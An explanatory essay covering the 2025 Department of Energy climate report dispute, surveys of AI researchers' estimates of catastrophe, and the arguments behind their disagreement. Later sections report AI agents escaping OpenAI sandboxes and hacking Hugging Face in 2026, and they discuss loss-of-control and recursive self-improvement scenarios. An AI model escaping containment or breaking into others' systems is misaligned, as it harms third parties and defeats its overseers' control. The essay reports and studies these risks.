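In *Consensus, or Not?*, Curry (2024) distinguishes a "scientific consensus", a stable set of ideas that organises research in a field, from a "consensus of scientists", a collective judgement that an institution sets out to produce, often at a government's request. She points out that nobody discusses whether there is a consensus that the Earth orbits the sun. The IPCC's procedures require its members to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus", so she considers its agreement partly a product of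 its rules. In *Climate Change: No Consensus on Consensus* (2013), she and Peter Webster argued that deliberately seeking agreement can reinforce researchers' biases and hide uncertainty. She also objects to how politicians use the consensus. In 2013, President Obama's Twitter account cited the study by Cook and colleagues as showing that 97% of scientists consider climate change "real, man-made and dangerous".

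Curry is right about the tweet, because Cook's team did not measure opinion on the danger of warming. She is also right that a negotiated text is weaker evidence than agreement that forms independently. But the best evidence of agreement on the cause comes from the research literature. Warming was already the leading view in the journals of the 1970s, before the IPCC existed, and the divisions in the citation network had closed by the early 1990s, when the IPCC had published only one full assessment. That looks like a scientific consensus by Curry's own definition. Reporting it is useful when the public doubts a settled result, and Curry herself counts expert agreement among the best indicators available to non-experts.

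Her criticism applies better to statements by professional bodies. In 2025 the American Meteorological Society said that those who study the evidence "overwhelmingly agree". *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (2025), a post on Curry's blog, called the statement "pathetic" and complained that the society's executive committee did not represent its members. A committee's statement is not a poll, but the meteorologists polled in 2021 also overwhelmingly agreed on the cause of warming.

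### The 2025 Department of Energy report

In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, chose Curry and four other researchers to review climate science for the Department of Energy (DOE). All five were already known for disputing mainstream conclusions. The others were John Christy and Roy Spencer, atmospheric scientists at the University of Alabama in Huntsville; Steven Koonin, a physicist and former chief scientist at the oil company BP; and Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist. In a foreword reproduced by Curry (2025), Wright called them a "diverse team of independent experts" and said that media coverage often distorts the science.

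Emails made public in a lawsuit show how officials guided the work. *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* (Waldman, 2026) identifies the organiser as Travis Fisher, a DOE adviser from the Cato Institute, a think tank that has opposed climate regulation. In April 2025 Fisher told the five that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would wait for their report and use it in drafting a rule. He also sent them relevant passages of the Clean Air Act. The EPA wanted to repeal its 2009 endangerment finding, which held that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare and gave the agency a legal basis for limiting emissions. Spencer wrote to the group that he hoped to provide enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call the finding's reasoning into question.

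Spencer has since said that he and his co-authors were told to address science rather than policy and were "kept in the dark" about how the government would use their work. His April email makes the second claim hard to accept. His comparison with the IPCC is a better argument, since governments also use its assessments to make policy. The DOE report differed from those assessments in that one official with a declared view had picked all five authors.

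The DOE released the report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, on 29 July 2025, the same day that the EPA proposed the repeal. It does not deny that carbon dioxide warms the planet. According to the DOE's summary, it finds that warming appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. It also finds that US historical data do not support claims of more frequent or intense hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts, and that American policy would have an "undetectably small" direct effect on the global climate. Most of these claims concern the size of the effect, its harm and how to respond, so 97% agreement on the cause can't refute them.

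More than 85 scientists answered the DOE report in a review of about 450 pages, submitted during the 30-day public comment period. *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, edited by Dessler and Kopp (2025), lists the main faults as selective use of evidence, too much emphasis on uncertainty, misquotation of published research and neglect of most of the literature. Tandon, Hickman and colleagues put the report's statements to specialists, including some whose work it cites, for *Factcheck*, a project of the climate news site Carbon Brief. The table shows four of the exchanges.

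| Claim in the DOE report | A specialist's reply |
|---|---|
| Extra carbon dioxide increases agricultural productivity. | The report omits the losses from warming, and its figures are more than double those in the best studies (David Lobell). |
| Climate models are too sensitive, so they exaggerate future warming. | The IPCC already allows for models that warm too much or too little (Veronika Eyring). |
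| The "greening" of the planet continues with no sign of slowing. | One of the papers cited for this concluded that drought had slowed it (Delphine Deryng). |
| Carbon dioxide is greening the planet, and even the Arctic is growing greener. | The paper cited on the Arctic found that warming was the main cause there (anonymous). |

Carbon Brief counted more than 100 false or misleading statements. That total is a loose measure because the specialists marked some true statements as misleading for what they left out, such as the statement that carbon dioxide helps plants grow. The citation errors are more serious because anyone can check them against the original papers.

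Koonin called the report peer-reviewed. Eight DOE scientists had commented on a draft, and Waldman quotes one who described its criticism of climate models as "unjustified (and at worst a biased) judgement". Fisher predicted in an email that the authors would reject most of the comments, while McKitrick says they went through every comment and revised the text. Even if McKitrick is right, no independent editor decided whether the revisions were good enough. The atmospheric scientist Andrew Dessler considers an independent editor's decision essential. He explains in *The Fix Is Still In* (2026) that journal authors must convince an editor that they have dealt with each criticism, and that the IPCC appoints review editors to check that its authors have done the same.

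The National Academies, private institutions that advise the US government on science, published their own review in September 2025. According to National Academies (2025), they paid for it from their own endowments, so neither the DOE nor its critics controlled the work. National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025) concludes that the 2009 finding was accurate and that stronger evidence now supports it. The committee called the evidence of current and future harm to Americans "beyond scientific dispute", which goes well beyond agreement on the cause of warming. The review and the DOE report conflict partly because they look at different hazards. The trends in the committee's summary include more extreme heat, heavier single-day rainfall and more severe wildfires, but not more hurricanes or tornadoes.

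### The lawsuits and the repeal

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued the DOE under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires many outside groups that advise federal agencies to work in the open. The department disbanded the five-member group on 3 September 2025, one day after public comments closed. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, said that the purpose was to make the lawsuit moot. The lawsuit continued, and on 30 January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the department had broken the law by letting the group meet in secret. He found that its members had given the department policy advice, not merely exchanged information. His ruling did not address the quality of the science. McKitrick (2026), in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, blames the lawsuit for suspending the group's work, which left its report a draft.

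The EPA's proposal to repeal the endangerment finding cited that draft at least 16 times, but the agency had changed its reasoning by the time it made the repeal final on 12 February 2026. The states, cities and environmental groups challenging the repeal described the change in a July court motion. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by a supporter of the repeal, quotes the motion at length. The challengers say that the EPA first relied on the DOE report in arguing that limiting vehicle emissions would be "futile", then disclaimed reliance on it in the final rule and substituted a new analysis that the public had never seen. The report therefore helped to launch the repeal, but the government does not openly base the final rule on it. The administration also argues that the law never gave the EPA the authority to limit these emissions, so judges could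 settle the case without deciding whether the five authors were right.

*GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that the repeal was still before the courts on 19 November 2026. Menton (2026) complained in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* that in April the federal appeals court in Washington had set deadlines for preliminary motions but none for the main arguments. One of the DOE report's five authors told Dessler that they have written a revised version in answer to their critics. Dissenters have also gained influence over official science elsewhere. The Trump administration has hired a skeptic to run the National Climate Assessment, the government's periodic review of climate change in the United States. Rotter (2026), writing on a contrarian blog, welcomed the appointment as a "stress test" in *Trump Admin Hires Skeptic to Run National Climate Assessment*.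 Dessler and Kopp had recommended the assessment as a better source than the DOE report.

### When dissent harms inquiry

Scientists depend on dissent to find their mistakes, so a philosopher who calls some of it harmful needs a way to tell which. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed one in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015). They start from inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one when the evidence is incomplete. If regulators act on a false alarm, the cost falls mainly on producers, such as oil companies. If they ignore a true one, it falls mainly on the public. Biddle and Leuschner hold that dissent from a hypothesis damages inquiry when four conditions are all met:

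1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The dissenters are unwilling to accept risks to producers, at the public's expense.
4. The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

Such dissent does harm by taking up scientists' time with objections that have little merit, and by intimidating them into avoiding a topic or understating their conclusions. There is some evidence of both in the DOE case. Dozens of researchers spent a month writing a 450-page rebuttal, and some of the specialists Carbon Brief consulted asked for anonymity because of the administration's attacks on science. The report arguably meets the four conditions too, if its critics are right about the misquotation. Spencer's phrase "reasonable scientific doubt" resembles the standard that protects defendants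 in criminal trials, and applying that standard to emissions means accepting a high risk to the public in order to spare producers a false alarm. There was also a benefit, since the EPA's plan and the report behind it prompted two large reviews of the evidence.

In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that no set of criteria reliably identifies harmful dissent, and that trying to identify it could silence valuable critics. The second condition is unreliable because established standards are sometimes wrong, and a dissenter may break one for good reason. The third depends on how much risk producers and the public ought to bear, a political question that scientists have no special authority to settle. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather give the public better grounds for trusting scientists than police scientists' critics. The four conditions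 also require a well-supported hypothesis and agreed standards of research, so they are little help in judging people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe.

In *When Is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), Boaz Miller, whose account of knowledge-based consensus appeared earlier, defends a revised test for inappropriate dissent. He keeps the criterion of unfairly distributed risk, asks whether the dissenters' standards of evidence fall outside the accepted range, and adds a condition on whether the process that produced the dissent was politically legitimate. Judge Young's ruling bears on that last condition, and outsiders can check how a panel was appointed more easily than its physics. But a panel that met in public could still have written the same report and misquoted the same papers.

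## What surveys of AI experts find about catastrophe

Climate pollsters ask scientists whether they accept a claim, whereas pollsters of AI researchers mostly ask for the probability of a disaster. This method, expert elicitation, is a structured way of asking experts for probabilities when data cannot settle a question. A person's own probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is informally called their p(doom). Published medians for experts and forecasters range from below 1% to 25%, depending mainly on whom the pollsters asked and what they counted as a catastrophe.

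### The 2023 survey of AI authors

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 it sent a survey invitation to about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment. 2,778 people took part, 15% of those contacted.

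Every respondent was told to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each person got a more direct question, chosen at random from three. The table shows the results that Grace and colleagues published in 2025 in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

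| Outcome | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of machines that do every task better | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

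Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so a consistent person cannot think it more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median for loss of control was twice as high. This doubling exaggerates a small difference in the answers. Most people answer in round numbers, and hardly anyone chose a figure between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half the group gives at least 10%. The share who did so was 47% for extinction from AI in general and 51% for loss of control, a difference small enough to be chance. The shares in the last column are therefore a steadier guide than the medians.

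AI researchers are hard to sort into optimists and "doomers" because many see a meaningful chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

It is also unclear what disaster respondents had in mind, as Katja Grace, who leads the survey, admits in *FAQ* (2025), a reply to critics. The direct questions combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, and some respondents wrote in other kinds of catastrophe. Grace thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. The answers therefore don't support headlines about a "5% risk of extinction".

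The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between the last two surveys, the average fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, even though the combined forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts invited authors from only two conferences in 2022 and from more in 2023. The wider sample probably does not explain the changes, because authors from the original two conferences answered the 2023 survey much like everyone else.

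These answers are three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 Grace described the results as "coming soon", but AI Impacts still listed none on its blog in January 2026.

### How a few high answers raise the average

On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%. Suppose nine researchers give these probabilities, in per cent:

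0, 1, 2, 5, **5**, 10, 10, 40, 75.

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is 148 ÷ 9 = 16.4%. The two highest answers account for 115 of the 148 points, and without them the mean drops to 4.7% while the median stays at 5%. If the most worried person raised their answer from 75% to 95%, the mean would rise to 18.7% and the median would still be 5%.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) re-examined 1,321 responses from researchers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. A journalist could truthfully report either the median estimate, a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, or the mean, a one-in-six chance. The mean is higher because it depends heavily on the highest estimates, whereas the median is unaffected by how high they are.

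The mean for the "extremely bad" outcome was only 9%, although its median was also 5%. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes on that question, which probably discouraged very high answers.

Kauk also put the general question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers varied much less than the researchers' did, but that is no reason to think 10% is right, because the models learned from text that probably included the published surveys. In 18% of their explanations, they referred to polls, experts, forecasters or the like. Someone who asks several chatbots about the danger could wrongly conclude that people agree about it.

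### Other surveys and a forecasting tournament

Grace and colleagues also review earlier surveys, whose results differ a good deal. In 2019 another team sent a survey to 2,652 authors from two of the same conferences, and 524 took part. The median probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguistics researchers, about 5% of the target population, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That result is hard to compare with the others, because a person who gives such a catastrophe a 2% chance might or might not call it plausible.

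In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recruited 88 superforecasters as well as specialists. Superforecasters are generalists whose past forecasts have proved highly accurate. The tournament defined human extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general.

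The superforecasters and AI experts also estimated the risk of catastrophe using a lower threshold than extinction: AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median was 2.1% and the AI experts' was 12%, between four and six times their medians for extinction. The superforecasters' figure for catastrophe is close to the AI experts' figure for extinction, so quoting the two without their definitions can make the groups seem to agree.

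In the tournament, the middle 90% of superforecasters' and experts' answers on extinction ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, even excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. There were also few AI experts, and the 95% confidence interval for their median ran from about 0.5% to 10%.

The experts were also atypical of their professions. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. All the forecasts closed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT and before most people had used such a system.

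The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Informed people's estimates can therefore differ by a factor of more than 160. Because the institute picked participants from both sides, the results can't show how many experts hold either view.

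### Forecasts from 2026

The institute's longitudinal panel provided the most recent large set of expert estimates, answering questions about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The questions used the tournament's lower threshold, which today would mean that AI kills more than 800 million people within five years.

The institute asked experts for separate estimates under two scenarios. In one, AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant to human workers, and in the other it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's estimate for each.

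| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Each figure for 2100 assumes a particular pace of progress, so neither is an overall forecast. Someone who accepted both figures and thought the two futures equally likely, with nothing in between, would put the overall risk at 6%, and could revise that estimate as evidence about the pace of progress comes in.

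The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. With rapid progress, the median estimate was 15% by 2100. The institute calculated what share of this risk each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. If progress is rapid, the typical panellist therefore considers AI more dangerous than all other threats combined, including pandemics and nuclear war. Some panellists objected that AI would be so involved in any disaster that the categories could not be separated.

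Estimates are far higher for much smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters gave 70% and the general public 35%. The superforecasters seem to expect serious accidents but doubt that these would cause human extinction, which they rated as unlikely in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some forecasters wrote that warning events would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of the world's population.

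Readers of *Introducing LEAP* noticed that the institute had presented one result as the forecasters' own probabilities, when the question had asked them to predict a later judgement by the panel. The institute corrected the text. Nobody has alleged the same problem with the catastrophe estimates, but the two kinds of question are easy to confuse in a summary, which is a reason to read the exact question before quoting the panel.

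People who work on existential risk gave much higher figures a few months earlier. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in that field and in AI safety, polled attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The lowest answer equalled the median in the 2023 survey of AI authors.

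The summit question didn't mention AI, so the 25% includes nuclear war and anything else that respondents feared. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought would not necessarily make the future bad. Another would not count a world as disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The sample was also skewed, because people who thought the danger negligible were unlikely to have built a career on it or been invited. The poll is useful for learning what the movement's leaders believe, but it is close to worthless as an estimate of expert opinion on AI.

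*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of sample matters. The researchers asked people at a Harvard University event almost the same general question that AI Impacts had asked 1,321 AI authors. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, around ten times the AI authors' 5%. The Harvard question added a qualification, offered ranges instead of a blank for a number, and was asked more than two years later, after a great deal of AI progress. Still, the most likely explanation for most of the gap is that people who attend an event about extinction from AI already take the risk seriously.

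### Why 3% and 5% answer different questions

A survey by University College London (UCL) is often contrasted with the AI Impacts figures. In 2024, UCL researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* is subtitled "Our survey suggests not".

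The 3% is the share of researchers who named existential risk, while the 5% is the median probability that researchers gave to extinction, so neither can be worked out from the other. If 100 researchers each gave extinction a 5% chance but worried most about misinformation because it is already happening, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and UCL would find that 0% named existential risk. If instead three of the 100 were certain of extinction and worried most about it, while the other 97 gave it no chance, UCL would find 3% and AI Impacts would report a median of zero.

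Another part of the 2023 survey suggests that the two results are compatible. AI Impacts asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. When the scenarios are ranked by how many people chose "extreme", a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrongly set came seventh. If AI Impacts had asked for a single greatest worry, about 3% might have chosen existential risk there too.

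An open question doesn't prompt respondents to think of extinction, so it is a good way to learn what is on researchers' minds. The UCL team says that this was the value of the exercise, not prediction. But a danger can be serious without being anyone's *greatest* worry, so the subtitle is too strong. The UCL sample also has weaknesses. Grace puts its response rate at 4% and notes that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She runs the rival survey and has a stake in the comparison, though a response rate is easy to check. The UCL answers also predate two years of rapid progress and may no longer describe what AI researchers worry about.

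### Do the objections undermine the surveys?

Most of the criticism has fallen on the AI Impacts survey, starting with the 85% of invited researchers who didn't reply. A small difference between them and the people who did reply would be enough to change the headline. Of the respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Suppose that 48.6% of the others would have done so. Then the share among everyone contacted would be

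(0.15 × 58%) + (0.85 × 48.6%) ≈ 50%,

and with any lower figure for the non-respondents the median would slip below 5%. So a gap of about ten percentage points between the two groups would do it. The climate polls are less exposed to this problem, because a result of 97% can lose ten points and still be an overwhelming majority.

Grace thinks a large bias is unlikely. Her best evidence is that respondents who said they had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. Fear of the danger presumably didn't draw these people to the survey, so an influx of worried researchers can't explain the 5%. Only about 10% of respondents described the topic as a particular interest of theirs. Few seem to have quit in protest either, since 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey.

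This is less effective against the opposite worry, that researchers who find the whole topic silly stayed away. Such people may never have given it much thought, and they would be missing from every part of the sample. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they hadn't taken part. Only twelve out of tens of thousands answered, too few to settle the question, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. It would be a far better test to pay some invitees much more than the usual $50, as Grace suggests, and check whether the extra recruits answer differently.

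Known differences in response rates push the estimates in both directions. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one researcher who ignored the invitation said that others with crowded inboxes would do the same, leaving a more junior and less wise sample. Respondents may well have been more junior, but that would hardly have changed the result, because Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of an extremely bad outcome.

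The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained in the same article that the questions were leading. His complaint has some basis. In the question about long-run outcomes, respondents are told to assume that machines will surpass people at everything, and human extinction is given as the example of a very bad result. The assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the answers, since between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the three direct questions, which leave it out, compared with 38% on the question that includes it. An effect from mentioning extinction is harder to rule out, because all four questions mention it. AI Impacts gave half of its respondents a set of questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up. Comparing their estimates with those of the other half would show how much the order matters.

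Dietterich also doubted that most people who fill in such surveys are "performing a careful risk analysis". Grace largely concedes this, calling the forecasts rough and accepting that experts contradict themselves when questions are reworded. She defends the surveys on the grounds that governments have to act on somebody's guess about the future, and that the answers disprove the common claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. The second argument is stronger, because the answers, if sincere, show that concern is widespread among AI researchers even if the forecasts are bad.

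Critics have also questioned the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which support work on AI risk. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find and that much of the money went to respondents, at $50 each, to reduce bias. It would be odd to spend $100,000 on that and then slant the questions to please a donor. This is a fair answer to the charge of deliberate distortion, but it doesn't rule out a subtler influence on which questions seem worth asking. The UCL researchers chose a different approach and asked about worries in general.

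The most unsettling objection is that a box marked "%" may prompt people to write a whole number such as 1 or 5 when they mean something much smaller, because few have any practice with very small probabilities. In a study by the team behind the 2022 tournament, members of the public with college degrees estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Those who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those who answered in percentages. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

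Grace doubts that AI researchers made this mistake. A person who meant one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that they all meant a tiny fraction of 1%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject had more chance to notice such an error, yet their estimates were similar or somewhat higher. As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. Even if it is real, the "1 in X" answers are not necessarily more accurate, since an example about lightning can lower people's estimates just as a percentage box can raise them.

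Her reasoning is persuasive for the higher answers but less so for the many people who wrote 1% or 5%. AI Impacts could easily settle the question by randomly giving half of its next respondents the "1 in X" form. If their median were also around 1 in 20, the objection would fail.

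## Why leading AI researchers disagree

Pollsters have measured how much AI researchers disagree about the risk of catastrophe but have seldom asked them why. The argument for worry has several steps, and critics reject different ones. Some doubt that current methods will lead to machines that could take over. Others think engineers can control such machines, or that society changes too slowly for a sudden disaster. Others care more about the harm AI already does.

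### The fear of losing control

Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and joined the company's board in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he expects that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without better alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it" and most people could die. Like many in this camp, he worries about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs an even better one.

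People could lose control of recursive self-improvement without deciding to give it up. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the academic computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines AI doing nearly all the work of building its successor while people only approve each step. He compares these people to a judge who must rule on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program, engineers will find it hard to overrule a superhuman system that recommends an even more capable successor.

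Geoffrey Hinton's starting point is that a company can run many copies of a model and pool what each copy learns, whereas people pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing. He, Yoshua Bengio and 23 others warned in a 2024 article in *Science* of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous AI.

Axios reported the first three estimates in the table. The last comes from *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026).

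| Person | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Andrew Ng, co-founder of the research group Google Brain | About 1 in 10 million | AI causes human extinction within a century |

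Amodei's figure covers more than extinction, and Ng gave his in 2023. Even so, Hinton's lower figure is a million times Ng's.

### Why sceptics think engineers can cope

Yann LeCun doubts that today's methods lead to machines capable of taking over. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, describes the reasons he gave at a meeting in Seoul in October 2026. He said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI only replays knowledge that people have already built up. He also said that it understands the physical world poorly, so capable robots will need an entirely new kind of system that can predict what to do next. Finally, he argued that an all-powerful machine can't suddenly appear because AI advances gradually in many separate fields.

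LeCun's exception is a large one because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software, and hacking also depends on software. A system that excelled only in these areas might still speed up its own development or break into computers. His point about robots is a better reason to doubt that AI could soon run factories and power grids without people.

The two camps draw opposite lessons from an incident in July 2026. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped from the sandboxes (isolated environments) in which OpenAI was running them and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable". He said that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and that the agents had done exactly what people asked, which is also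 the behaviour Stuart Russell warned about. LeCun and Russell differ over whether better engineering will keep solving the problem as systems improve. In Seoul, LeCun said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. But engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes, and AI developers can't learn that way if the first serious accident is irreversible.

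The machine-learning pioneer Michael Jordan also blames bad engineering. When Cerf (2026) asked him about Hinton's argument in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the newspaper *Libération*, Jordan described it as claiming that researchers have worked out how the brain works, that they can reproduce it in silicon, and that combining what many copies learn would bring exponential growth. He finds none of these claims credible. Hinton's conclusion could hold even if the first claim is false, since software might surpass people without working as a brain does. Nobody has settled the harder question of whether pooled learning would keep producing large gains.

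Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, disputes the last step. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that superintelligence will probably arrive eventually, but says he has never seen a sophisticated account of how a hostile one would kill everyone. This is a stronger objection to predictions of extinction than to predictions of loss of control, which would be a catastrophe even if most people survived.

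### Why some expect slow change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree with those worried about AI that it is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations adapt will limit its effects. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. In their view, many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics both wrongly assume that superintelligence would remove such obstacles.

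The "normal technology" position grew out of the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate the central claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. In their view, many limits on a system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They therefore want governments to focus more on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, than on the speed of development.

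The Hugging Face incident is a difficulty for this view, because the agents broke into another organisation's systems during an experiment, not after a product launch. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that stronger security, which is a form of resilience, would have stopped the agents. Loss of control would then depend on whether outside defences can hold against a system that actively looks for ways around them.

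Kapoor and colleagues don't dismiss recursive self-improvement either. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. An AI that can't judge which research ideas are worth pursuing would struggle to improve itself without people. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which could show that their scepticism is mistaken.

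### Critics who put present harms first

Another group considers the extinction debate a distraction. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that panic about rogue machine minds and utopian hype both rest on bad metaphors, which misdirect public concern and distort policy. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that the scientists who coined it in the 1950s were partly trying to win funding. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites other researchers who question the scientific standing of claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.

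If Bender is right, the question "How likely is AI to cause extinction?" is badly formed. But researchers can narrow it to a particular kind of system, such as an agent that writes software and acts on the internet.

Much of this dispute is about which risks to prioritize, more than how likely they are. One respondent to Field's survey wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", but someone can believe that and also fear extinction. Governments can also address several dangers at once. As Constantin points out, a single paragraph of the European Union's AI Act lists disinformation and major accidents alongside loss of control. The critics' stronger argument is that public attention is limited, so a focus on extinction can crowd out all other risks.

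### From the 2023 statement to the 2026 warnings

The public split widened in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, coordinated an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. In May many prominent AI scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that the world should make it a priority to keep AI from wiping out humanity, just as it should with threats like pandemics and nuclear war. It included no policy proposals, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it. Until recently, Hinton had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. He left Google that month so he could speak freely.

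On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

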